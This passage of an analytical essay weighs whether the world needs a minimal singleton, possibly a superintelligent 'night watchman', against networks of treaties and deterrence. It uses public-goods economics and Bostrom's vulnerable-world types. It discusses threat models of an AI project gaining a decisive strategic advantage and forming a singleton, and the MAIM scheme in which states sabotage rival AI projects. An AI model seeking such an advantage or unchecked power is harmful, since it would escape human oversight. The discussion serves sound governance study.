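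A minimal singleton could supply the secure enforcement this plan depends on. That would largely answer Bostrom's worry about robbery, and he lists guaranteed property rights among the ways a singleton might protect eudaemonic agents. Private arrangements might also slow the drift in values. Bostrom suggests that an upload could give a trusted copy of itself the power to reverse any change the original would have rejected beforehand.

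But secure property protects what eudaemonic agents own, not their share of all resources. In the worked example, they kept everything they had and still ended up with half a percent of the total. That is enough for somebody who wants good lives to continue somewhere, but far too little for somebody who wants most of the universe's resources to support them. Much of the dispute over whether peace and property are enough stems from this difference in what people want.

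Owners can also suffer losses without any theft. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* imagines a hundred trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal, after which newcomers would have to buy oxygen at market rates. Inflation could also legally wipe out human savings. Contracts meant to last forever have failed before. Medieval English donors endowed chantries so that priests would pray for their souls in perpetuity, but in 1547 Parliament dissolved the chantries and the Crown took the endowments. The authority that should have enforced the bequests had changed its religion and wanted the money. A singleton that promised only to keep the peace and protect property would still have to decide whether clean air counts as property, and uphold that decision even when nearly everyone alive disagreed.

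### What evidence would help

The rise of farming shows that competition can spread a way of life that few people would have chosen. Assadi recounts how farmers displaced hunter-gatherers because they got more food from the same land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. But many inefficient practices survive today. For example, countries often restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspects that such practices last because people are rich and because technology changes too fast for selection to catch up. Historians could test this by checking whether institutions that sacrificed output declined faster in poor societies with stable technology. If they did not, Bostrom's argument would be weaker.

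*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues, more hopefully, that evolution favours cooperation. As a first check, it cites evidence that people have become less violent and less prejudiced. These changes came mostly while people were growing richer, so they are weak evidence about competition at subsistence. Cooperation would not rule out the Mindless Outsourcers either, since unconscious modules might cooperate very well.

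Experiments with AI systems could be more direct. Researchers could let a population of agents earn resources and copy themselves, with small variations, in proportion to what they earned, and give some of them aims that take effort and earn nothing. If those agents kept their share of the population when the researchers enforced only peace and property, the case for steering selection would be weaker. If they dwindled, the researchers could tax their competitors and see whether the tax worked or the competitors learned to pass as exempt. Another experiment could have complete agents compete against assemblies of rented modules with the same budget, which would test the economics of outsourcing but not whether the winners were conscious.

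## The case for having no singleton

People who want no singleton mostly accept that arms races, plagues and runaway competition are dangerous. They think that a highest authority with even a few duties would be more dangerous, or that independent powers can deal with these dangers without one.

### How bad governments end

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, but in 2005 he set out the basic objections to one. If a singleton turns bad, a whole civilization does, not just one state. A singleton would also lack the outside pressures that usually limit the damage a bad state does. A state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Other states may invade or intervene, some of the state's people may emigrate, foreign inventions may reach it, and happier societies may inspire reform or revolution.

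Roughly three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and most of those who stayed could watch West German television. In 1989, mass protests and a new wave of emigration brought the regime down within months. If East Germany had governed the whole world, its citizens would have had no other country to move to and no foreign television to watch.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), argues that free countries weaken even a secure dictatorship. A totalitarian regime lasts only if its leaders' successors still believe in it. Isolation would help keep them believing, but an isolated regime falls dangerously behind its rivals, so it has to expose its future leaders to demoralizing outside influences. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world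 government, and the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. A night-watchman ASI, which might never need a successor, would come close to combining both dangers.

The law professor Somin (2017) supports globalization but objects to world government in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*. The Cato Institute's summary of his essay stresses that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". It adds that voters, who already know too little about national politics, would know even less about world politics.

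A minimalist can point out that a narrow singleton would leave many states beneath it, so people could escape a bad national government by moving to another state. Moving would not free them from the singleton itself. If a night watchman's search for bioweapons became oppressive, a family in Peru would still be subject to it after moving to Portugal.

A singleton could also do great harm while doing very little. Hanson thinks existing forms of government are too incompetent to manage a whole world for long. But in *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries that futarchy, his proposal for choosing policies by betting on which will best achieve agreed goals, might be competent enough. Suppose a world futarchy aimed only to last as long as possible and to please its residents in the meantime. It might be very good at preventing rivals while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction.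 Its scope would be small, but the rivals it prevented might have reversed the decline.

### One power or ten

In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, Hanson compares a government to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when the mood is suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. A world government would need vastly more luck to last a trillion years. If there are many powers and one destroys itself, others take over its place and resources. A reader objects that governments do not change at random, since elections and constitutions slow them down and various forces pull them back from extremes. That reduces the risk, but even a small risk matters over a long enough period.

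Whether several powers are safer than one depends on whether their failures spread. Suppose any great power has a 1% chance per century of destroying itself. A single world government would then have about a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand years. With ten independent powers, the chance that all of them destroyed themselves in the same century would be one in a hundred billion billion. But if the self-destruction of any one also destroyed the rest, civilization would have only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting ten thousand years. Hanson recognizes that a large enough power could destroy civilization by destroying itself, so his argument favours many powers only if they cannot easily destroy one another.

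A singleton might also decay slowly. *Will World Government Rot?* gives the example of large software systems, in which each change tends to create new dependencies until the owners give up and rewrite the system. Legal codes also become tangled, though the emperor Justinian managed to simplify Rome's. New firms replace old ones that stop growing, but nothing would replace a decayed singleton. Hanson asks whether keeping global governance very simple and modular would prevent this. If so, rot is a reason to prefer a minimal singleton to a large one, but not much of a reason to have none.

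### Would a singleton hold together?

Wolf Tivy, in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), argues that no singleton could last. He says minds and states are fairly unified only while they pursue narrow goals against outside resistance. A power that ruled everything would have no external enemy to make its factions cooperate. Its armies, industries and cities would compete for sovereignty and sometimes fight, and war destroys any values that do not help to win it. He adds that values become unclear as they succeed. Eighteenth-century Americans had a fairly clear idea of liberty, but Tivy thinks liberty has since changed the world so much that the idea has become ambiguous and sometimes harmful.

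AI researchers once hoped to design agents that would provably keep their goals and cooperate with copies of themselves. Tivy thinks this effort failed for deep reasons, and cites Gödel's incompleteness theorems and related results on what formal systems cannot prove about themselves. These results are weaker evidence than he suggests, because a machine can follow a rule reliably without being able to prove everything about its own reasoning. Mathematicians have even used Löb's theorem, one of the results he cites, to prove that certain simple programs will cooperate after reading each other's code.

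His political argument is better. A narrow mandate would give factions fewer things to fight over, but control of the enforcer would still be the greatest prize in the world. However, if singletons always collapse, Caplan has less reason to fear a permanent tyranny. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can still support life. But the collapse could be terrible, since factions might fight for control with the most powerful weapons ever made.

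Tivy also does not think a world without a singleton would be safe for humans. He expects artificial general intelligence, if it works, to cause human extinction, and he is inclined to trust the process of struggle that would lead to it. People who do not share that trust may agree with him about factions and still want some protection.

### Hanson's doubts about the vulnerable world

The case for a singleton would be weaker if the dangers it is meant for were not growing. Hanson (2018) raised this possibility in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about Bostrom's paper. Many people in technology were then saying that guns, germs, planes and computer hacking were letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson had not seen anyone present data showing such a trend for any of these harms. He later added the writer Kevin Kelly's remark that a person working alone today cannot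 kill more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality. The index rose ever faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 was about as lethal per dollar as a nuclear weapon, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. A reader objected that people who steal a weapon do not pay what it cost to build.

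The absence of a past trend is some evidence against a weapon like an easily made nuclear bomb, but Bostrom's argument requires only one such technology, and past technologies may tell us little about it. AI could also change the trend by doing work that would otherwise take a support team. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that widely available AI hackers and virologists would lower the barriers for rogue actors.

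Hanson's other objection does not depend on the data. He suspects that extreme scenarios make bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every unlikely disaster that more governance would prevent, one can imagine another that it would cause, and it is very hard to weigh them. Bostrom said almost nothing about the downsides of global governance because they were already well known. Hanson replies that the upsides are well known too, and that anyone who looks for new upsides should also look for new downsides. That seems right, and it counts against treating the vulnerable world hypothesis as a complete case for a singleton, though Bostrom never said it was one.

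### Mutual restraint among states

The political scientist Daniel Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons make the present order too dangerous. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he proposes what he calls negarchy, in which states bind one another through shared laws, divided powers and strong arms-control institutions. This differs from anarchy, in which nobody has authority over the states, and from hierarchy, in which somebody rules them. Princeton University Press describes the book as a case for "mutually restraining world government".

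His critic Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, reports two reasons for preferring this to a world state. Governments have killed enormous numbers of their own people, and nobody could escape a world state that did the same. A world government would also have no foreign enemies, so its founders could leave out the military forces that ordinary states need and might turn on their citizens.

Under such a scheme, arms-control inspectors would presumably look for violations and the other members would act together against a violator. Deudney hopes that even the strongest states will depend on the regime for their security and so have a reason to keep it working. If the other members failed to act, the violator could be left with nuclear weapons among disarmed neighbours.

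Craig doubts that this can work without hierarchy. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so a regime would need substantial powers over every state to find them reliably. Craig thinks only the United States could run such a regime, and that Russia and China would therefore refuse to join. If they stayed out, the members would have to remain armed against them, and the world would be much as it is now. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise finds that Russia, North Korea, Pakistan, Israel and several American allies feel too threatened to consider giving up nuclear deterrence, and that adversaries resist even balanced mutual restraint.

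If Deudney's union could reliably disarm all its members and stop any from leaving, it would nearly be a singleton, even without a president or a capital. He and the minimalist would then disagree mostly about how to divide the power at the top.

### Overlapping authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who managed shared resources without a ruler, and argued for many overlapping authorities, each suited to a particular problem. The fishers of Alanya limited the number of licences, drew lots for their starting places, and took turns at the fishing spots. Assadi mentions farmers in Spain and the Philippines who share scarce water through similar arrangements.

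Fishers in Alanya can easily detect a violation of the rota, because whoever goes to their assigned spot for the day can see whether somebody else is there. If the fishers fail to enforce the rota once, somebody loses a day's catch. If they keep failing, the rota breaks down and the fish may run out, but they have time to notice and correct the problem first.

Assadi's international example is the successful campaign to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The campaign later survived a serious violation. In 2018 independent atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell again. The ozone layer could tolerate the delay in finding the violation, but a treaty on engineered viruses would be almost useless if it took several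 years to discover one.

### Defences that work against anyone

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes making attacks less effective, so that the world depends less on catching attackers. He favours technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. For example, clean indoor air protects office workers from a virus whether a state or terrorist released it or it spread naturally from bats, and nobody has to identify an attacker or agree on a punishment.

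Such defences would not be enough if one group came to control them. In his essay "Balance of power" (December 2025), Buterin identifies the state, corporations and uncontrolled civil society as three centres of power. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, he thinks people value the progress these bring but fear any of them becoming too strong. One of his remedies, adversarial interoperability, means connecting new products to a dominant company's system without its permission, so that users can leave without losing everything they have there.

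How widely a defence spreads matters a great deal. Assadi notes that if only one nuclear power could block missiles, it might use its own nuclear weapons to conquer the world. In that case, a perfect shield would help create a singleton. Defences can also fail, and then there is no backup. A town with excellent air filters has no protection against a pathogen that spreads through food, unless somebody has prepared for that too.

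### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a way for rival states to prevent one another from using AI to dominate the world. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state makes an aggressive bid for superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The expectation of sabotage should deter any state from trying.

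The rivals detect violations through espionage and inspection, and they also respond to them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a ladder of escalation that runs from cyberattacks and corrupting models to destroying data centres or the supply chains for AI chips. The threat alone might make states police themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They expect that states will be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, and argue that the right measures could turn that temptation into stable deterrence. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, those measures include communication between the rivals, mutual observation, and building data centres in rural areas, where an attack would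 not kill civilians.

Much of the criticism concerns detection. Unlike a missile launch, a new training method may be invisible from outside. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could deny a rival progress. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that a state might be unable to identify its attacker or to retaliate. Better defences for data centres might even make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

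If the rivals notice too late or do nothing, the leading project may gain a decisive strategic advantage and create a singleton on its own terms. MAIM could also lead towards a singleton if it succeeds. Two superpowers that permanently prevented everyone, including each other, from building superintelligence would resemble the stable alliance of leading powers that Bostrom counts as a singleton. MAIM is most clearly an alternative to a singleton if it is temporary or if several powers remain able to enforce it.

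### When one defector is enough

The minimalist replies that all these arrangements work best when a single violation is survivable. Alanya's fishery can survive a fisher who cheats, and the ozone layer can survive a few illegal factories. But protection against a virus that could kill billions is a weakest-link good, meaning that the least careful participant determines how well everyone is protected. Defensive technology would help, but there may not be a good defence against every weapon.

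Suppose twenty states could each build a weapon capable of ending civilization, and each has a 1% chance per year of trying. There would be an attempt about every five years. If the other states stopped 95% of attempts, civilization would have only an even chance of lasting seventy years. To reduce the danger to 1% per century, they would have to stop 99.95%.

A singleton might stop violations better than a network of states, but it could also become a tyranny. If tyranny has a 10% chance of happening in the first century and would be as bad as extinction, a network that stops more than about 99.5% of attempts is safer over that century, even if the singleton would stop them all. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how either option could be safer. Those who reject a singleton need to show that states can detect and stop violations very reliably, and minimalists need to show that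 an authority nobody can remove is very unlikely to go wrong.

Governments are pursuing agreements with each other on AI that leave states as the highest authorities. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI, with a channel for incidents.

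Whether such agreements could grow into an adequate network depends partly on verification. Assadi suggests that cryptographic methods might one day let a state prove a fact about its weapons without revealing anything else. The United States might now have difficulty proving that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without making them easier to destroy. Better proofs would make broken promises easier to notice, though states would still have an incentive to break them. The time available to respond matters just as much. Other states can inspect, argue and impose sanctions if a forbidden AI project needs two years and an enormous data centre, but if it needs only two weeks and ordinary computers, they will probably have to prevent it in advance, and the inspectors will need something close to a singleton's powers.

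When time allows, states also have reason to try treaties first, because they can still create a singleton later if a network of treaties proves inadequate, but they may never be able to undo a singleton. This reason no longer holds if one project is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because waiting would let the winner of the race decide what kind of singleton there will be.

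## Which functions need a single authority

States could try treaties first against every global danger, but treaties work much better against some dangers than others. How small a singleton could be therefore depends on which tasks only a single authority can perform and what else it must do to perform them.

### The candidates

In 2005 Bostrom listed four coordination problems that a world of many independent powers might be unable to solve. The first is arms races, which are costly even when nobody fights. The second is a race to settle space, in which competing colonists would burn up resources that everyone could have shared. The third is extreme inequality, in which a state, an elite or a single person uses a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. The winner might form a singleton in the process, but Bostrom thinks one created beforehand could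 have shared the gains more fairly. The fourth is evolution towards a radically dystopian world.

Another candidate is blocking threats to the singleton's own supremacy, which a singleton must do by definition. If black balls are possible, the candidates also include controlling weapons that small groups could make and limiting slow damage to the climate. Asteroids, natural diseases and the standards that let aircraft and ships communicate are also global matters, and the night-watchman proposal includes further duties. That makes about a dozen functions, but the number depends heavily on how one describes them.

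### What counts as one function

The number of functions an authority has depends on whether one counts the harms it prevents, the activities it regulates, the actors it governs or the powers it holds. An authority that exists only to prevent engineered pandemics has one function if one counts harms. But it may regulate five or six activities, such as DNA synthesis, laboratory work, equipment sales, the publication of results and the use of AI models that give biological advice. The actors it governs might be 193 states or every hobbyist with a centrifuge, and its powers might include watching, forbidding, searching and arresting.

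Mandates usually name a harm or a broad field, which makes them look smaller than they are. The United States Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that this power covered wheat that an Ohio farmer, Roscoe Filburn, grew to use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. A mandate to prevent human extinction would also name a single function, and it could cover much more activity than the commerce power does.

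People living under a singleton would notice its powers and the activities it regulated more than the harms it prevented. Anyone who promises them a minimal singleton should therefore say what powers and regulation each function would involve.

### A test of what a function contains

One function contains another if nobody can perform the first reliably without the second. For example, collecting an income tax contains finding out what people earn. It does not contain running schools, because a government can collect the tax without running them, even though educated people earn more and pay more tax.

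How much control a function requires depends largely on how reliably it must prevent harm. Police can prevent most burglaries without a camera in every house, but they could not prevent every burglary that way. The worse the harm, the fewer failures people will tolerate, and the more control the function will require.

The test identifies which tasks are necessary, but not who must do them. If preventing pandemics includes inspecting laboratories, national inspectors might do that while a central authority checked their work. Inspection would be a core function only if the singleton had to inspect the laboratories itself.

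### Working through engineered pandemics

Bostrom imagines a technology that would let five semi-skilled people, working for a year, make a pathogen that could kill billions if released at a single point. He thinks civilization in the semi-anarchic default condition would probably not survive more than a few years with this technology.

To stop anyone from making the pathogen, somebody must find out who is trying. If the work requires special equipment, this may only require regulating one industry. Bostrom suggests background checks for some laboratory staff, licences for amateur biologists, and a few closely monitored companies that would synthesize DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines. But if ordinary kitchen equipment were enough, prevention would require watching people in their kitchens.

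Censoring biology journals might delay the spread of dangerous findings, but no authority could rely on it. Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap at best, because other scientists can rediscover what one of them suppresses. Secrets that many people share are also hard to keep. If a thousand scientists each independently had a 99.5% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them did would be less than 1%.

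Preventing pandemics would require adequate safeguards in every state, so somebody must be able to deal with a state that lacks them. If the state has too little money or too few trained inspectors, others can supply both. If it refuses to adopt safeguards, somebody must be able to overrule its government, which may require the ability to disarm it if it has nuclear weapons. An authority that could do this would have most of what a singleton would need to block rival powers.

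The functions that need a single authority may include some peacekeeping too. The preface to the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) suggests that eradicating smallpox may have been possible only because Sudan's long civil war paused. The World Health Organization ran the campaign but had no authority to intervene in the war. Inspectors looking for a dangerous laboratory would have similar trouble in a country where armies were fighting over the roads.

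This function would leave governments to set most taxes, write school curricula, and decide who may marry and what counts as murder. They could also license their own laboratories and arrest their own terrorists. The central authority would only have to verify that every government was doing this licensing and policing, and compel any that refused. This partly supports the minimalist view, but both tasks would reach deep into national life. Protective technology could reduce them. If cleaner air and very fast vaccines made even the worst pathogen survivable, nobody would need to overrule a government to prevent the pathogen's release.

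### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists use the concept of a *public good* to analyse which tasks people will perform without compulsion. A public good is something that people can enjoy without leaving less for others, and nobody can be excluded from it. A clear view of a meteor shower is an example. Since people who pay nothing benefit as much as people who pay, everybody is tempted to free-ride. National governments overcome this by taxing people. There is no world government to tax states, so states must supply global public goods voluntarily or not at all.

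The temptation to free-ride is stronger for some public goods than for others. With a summation good, such as cuts in pollution, the amount provided is the sum of what everyone contributes. With a weakest-link good it is the smallest contribution, and with a best-shot good it is the largest. Economists had traditionally assumed the first kind, and Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out the other two in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. If three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, the world has 16 units of a summation good, 2 of a weakest-link good or 9 of a best-shot good.

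Hirshleifer showed that voluntary supply of a public good falls short by much less when the smallest contribution sets the amount (the "weakest link"), and by more when the largest does (the "best shot"). If ten farmers each maintain a stretch of the same sea wall, a farmer who leaves his stretch low will flood his own fields, and no neighbour can make up for it by building higher. But if the farmers need someone to invent a better pump, each would rather wait for another to do it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions with human subjects in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed them.

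This seems to undercut the minimalist's view that the world most needs a singleton for weakest-link goods. But the ten farmers all want dry fields and can all build a wall. A state, by contrast, may be unable to afford its safeguards, may care about privacy more than its neighbours do, or may secretly want the weapon. None of these problems is free-riding, and money would solve only the first.

Distrust can also weaken a state's own efforts. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good. Each country receives only a fraction of the global benefit from its own prevention and cannot rely on others to stop an attack. It is therefore likely to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

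### Five kinds of global good

In *Why cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes five kinds of global public good. Three correspond to Hirshleifer's: single best efforts (Hirshleifer's best shots), weakest links, and aggregate efforts (Hirshleifer's sums). Barrett adds mutual restraint, where states agree on what they ought not to do, and coordination, where they agree on what they ought to do.

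Deflecting an asteroid is a single best effort, so it does not need a world authority. In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small and harmless asteroid, and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The mission cost roughly $325 million, which one rich country could easily afford. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) notes that a nation might gain enough from such a defence to build it alone, though its leaders would still prefer somebody else to pay. However, a state able to push an asteroid away from the Earth might one day be able to push one towards it, and preventing that would require restraint from everyone with the technology.

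The eradication of smallpox was a weakest-link good, because the virus could have spread again from any country that still had it. In 1967 the disease killed between 1.5 and 2 million people. According to the Center for Global Development, the campaign from 1967 to 1979 cost about $23 million a year. International donors paid $98 million of the total, and the countries where smallpox was endemic paid $200 million. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Because the United States no longer has to vaccinate against smallpox or treat it, it saves the equivalent of its entire contribution every 26 days.

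The International Task Force on Global Public Goods estimates that smallpox eradication benefits the world by $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, the present value is $45 billion, which is 459 times what the donors paid and about 150 times what donors and endemic countries spent together. Yet the campaign nearly failed. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, finds this puzzling, since theory suggests that countries should not have been tempted to free-ride. Some countries were too poor to eliminate the disease without help, and others were slow to provide it. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, voted to oblige members to pay about a third of the external aid. Voluntary donations came in slowly, even when the virus survived only in the Horn of Africa. The campaign needed a better way to collect money, but it did not need an authority that could overrule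 governments.

Protecting the ozone layer is an aggregate effort, since cutting emissions of CFCs and similar chemicals has the same effect wherever it happens. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, without controls, half of the ozone would be gone by 2100. If only the United States applied the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to restrict these chemicals, the loss would still be 49%. If all the parties applied it, the loss would be 1.2%. For the United States, the benefits of acting alone were 65 times the cost, so it had good reason to act even without the others. It had an even better reason to bring them in, because the benefits of acting together were 170 times the cost.

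The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gave countries a reason to join. It took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Its members then restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so each new member made staying out more expensive. From 1990, rich members also paid poor ones the extra cost of complying. Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which bound only 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without cutting their own emissions. Anomaly calls this analysis plausible but incomplete, because CFCs had fairly cheap and effective substitutes, while cleaner energy cost much more than fossil fuels. A new technology can therefore sometimes solve a problem that would otherwise require a stronger authority.

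Mutual restraint has a more mixed record. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without any inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons until the early 1990s. A related problem with fishing treaties is that each country gains if the others fish less. The body that manages Atlantic tuna threatened trade restrictions and imposed some, but these penalties, which had worked for CFCs, were too mild for tuna. The body had only about 35 members in 2006, so a country that ignored it could still sell its fish in a very large market elsewhere.

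Coordination is the easiest kind, because states gain by doing what others do. Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a notice of a talk by Barrett, gives international time as an example. An international conference chose the Greenwich meridian in 1884. France held out until 1911, then adopted Greenwich time without military coercion, calling it Paris time less nine minutes and 21 seconds. Air traffic controllers learn English for similar reasons.

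States can sometimes turn a problem of restraint into one of coordination. Oil tankers used to carry seawater in their empty oil tanks and flush it out at sea. From the 1920s governments tried to limit how much oil ships released, but could not see what happened far from shore. In the 1970s they instead required tankers to have separate tanks for seawater, which any port inspector could check. As more ports refused entry to old tankers, owners had more reason to buy new ones. By 2003 the convention covered almost 97% of the world's tonnage, and the International Task Force on Global Public Goods describes compliance as perfect. Governments needed much less power to address the same harm once they regulated tanks instead of oil releases. Requiring DNA synthesizers to refuse dangerous sequences might work in a similar way, provided nobody could easily build one that did not.

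### A chain with 193 links

Suppose that preventing an engineered pandemic requires all 193 members of the United Nations to maintain adequate safeguards. If each independently has a 99% chance of doing so, the chance that they all do is 0.99^193, or about 14%. If each has a 99.9% chance, it is about 82%. For a 99% chance that no state lapses, each would have to be about 99.995% reliable.

A central body could improve these odds without running anyone's laboratories. If each state lapsed 1% of the time, but inspectors found and corrected nine lapses out of ten, the chance of full protection would rise from 14% to 82%. Advice and money could probably fix a broken alarm or train a guard, but they would not persuade a government that refused on principle or was hiding a weapons programme. If more than a tenth of lapses were deliberate in this way, inspectors who could not compel governments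 to comply could not reach 82%.

If only 20 states had the necessary equipment and each was 99% reliable, there would be about an 82% chance that all of them complied. Keeping the equipment scarce would do roughly as much good as making every government in the world ten times less likely to lapse, and it would probably be far less intrusive.

These figures are crude, because a lapse need not lead to an attack, and a country with poor safeguards may have nobody who wants to release a virus. States also copy one another, so their lapses would not be independent. If they tended to succeed together, full compliance would be more likely than the calculation implies, but so would many failures at once. The risk of a lapse also accumulates over time. If each state has a 0.999 chance of avoiding a lapse in a single year, and each year is independent of the last, the chance of ten years without a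 lapse anywhere is about one in seven.

### Four ways for the world to be vulnerable

Bostrom divides the technologies that could devastate civilization into four types, by who would cause the damage and why. These types correspond roughly to Barrett's kinds of public good.

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction. Protection is a weakest-link good if one release can kill billions. If each attack destroys one city, as with an easily made nuclear bomb, total damage depends on the number of attacks, and civilization might survive one careless state. Protection then depends more on the combined effort of all states, at least if people cannot smuggle the bombs abroad.

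In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating, such as launch a nuclear first strike. Safety depends on mutual restraint among a few states, and Bostrom notes that the danger would be much smaller if they regarded one another as Finland and Sweden do. Watching citizens more closely, his main remedy for Type 1, would do little here and might make things worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. Bostrom also puts a race to build machine superintelligence in this category, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to a more reckless competitor.

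A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe, so preventing it is an aggregate effort. Appeals to conscience would probably not be enough. Bostrom guesses that a gain of less than 1% of yearly income might tempt half of the world's people to do the damaging thing. But an authority could usually punish offenders afterwards and could miss a few without catastrophe, so it would need much less surveillance than for Type 1.

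A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger in a technology that sensible people would choose to use. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, and 8 at most. They had overlooked how one form of lithium would react, and the bomb yielded 15. If such a mistake had concealed a danger to the whole atmosphere, nobody would have survived to correct it. Coordination by a singleton would not solve this problem, because by Bostrom's definition even well-coordinated people would go ahead. They need better knowledge, and providing it is a single best effort problem, since one physicist who finds the error may be enough. But once people know of the danger, some may still gain by taking the risk. Bostrom suggests that the leaders of the Manhattan Project might have accepted a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere if they feared that Germany would get the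 bomb first. The problem would then be one of mutual restraint, which knowledge alone would not solve.

### Goals that not everyone shares

Two of Bostrom's four coordination problems from 2005, arms races and a space race, fit this scheme well because every participant could be better off if all held back. Extreme inequality does not fit, because the actor who would win everything would not be better off if stopped. Harmful evolution fits only in part. Almost everyone would want to prevent a future without conscious beings, but some people would not object to a future in which everyone is content with a life of drudgery.

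Anomaly criticizes Barrett for similarly overextending the concept of global public goods to include human rights and bans on some kinds of genetic engineering. Anomaly argues that an outcome people collectively want is different from one that a moral theory recommends. If Anomaly is right, the economics of public goods can show how much authority a shared goal requires, but an authority that equalized wealth or favoured certain kinds of mind would first have to decide what the goal was.

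The dependency test shows that Bostrom's problems overlap. To end arms races reliably, an authority would have to stop secret breakthroughs, which would also prevent the most extreme inequality he describes. It would not have to reduce ordinary differences in wealth. An authority that steers evolution must also block rivals, since they could otherwise ignore its rules, but it could block rivals without steering evolution.

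### The least authority that would do

The table below uses four levels of central authority. With none, states act on their own. An information-sharing body collects facts or publishes standards but commands nobody. Under a treaty, states accept obligations and may attach penalties, but they can refuse to join and can usually leave. Under compulsion, somebody can force an unwilling state to comply.

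Compulsion does not always require a singleton. In 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait after the Security Council authorized it to use all necessary means. No coalition could safely have done the same to the Soviet Union. In the table, "compulsion" refers to compulsion that would work against the strongest states.

The entries are judgements, and each assumes that the function has to work well enough to avert the harm named.

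| Function | Kind of good | Least central authority | What would change the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards for time, aircraft and ships | Coordination | Information sharing | A treaty, if some states would profit from a different standard |
| Deflecting asteroids | Single best effort | None, if one capable state is willing | A treaty or compulsion, if states could aim asteroids at the Earth |
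| Finding hidden dangers in new technology | Single best effort | Information sharing | A treaty or compulsion, if somebody would gain by taking a known risk |
| Eradicating a natural disease | Weakest link | A treaty, mainly to share costs | Compulsion, if a government kept vaccinators out |
| Limiting damage to the ozone layer or climate | Aggregate effort | A treaty with penalties | Less, if clean substitutes became cheaper; compulsion, if a few large polluters could cause disaster alone |
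| Stopping a pathogen that anyone could make and that could kill billions | Weakest link | Compulsion | A treaty, if a few suppliers controlled the equipment; perhaps none, if defences made attacks survivable |
| Preventing arms races and war between great powers | Mutual restraint | A treaty, while each side could retaliate after an attack | Compulsion, if striking first became safe or cheating became invisible |
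| Preventing a reckless race to ASI | Mutual restraint | A treaty, while training needs large and visible data centres | Compulsion, if small hidden projects could succeed |
| Preventing a ruinous race into space | Mutual restraint | A treaty, while few can launch settlers | Compulsion, if settlers could soon travel beyond anyone's reach |
| Stopping one actor from dominating the rest | Not a good for the actor stopped | Compulsion | A treaty, if technological leads stayed small and easy to see |
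| Steering evolution away from a world without conscious beings | Mutual restraint | Compulsion | A treaty, if there were few powers and none could conquer or outgrow the others |
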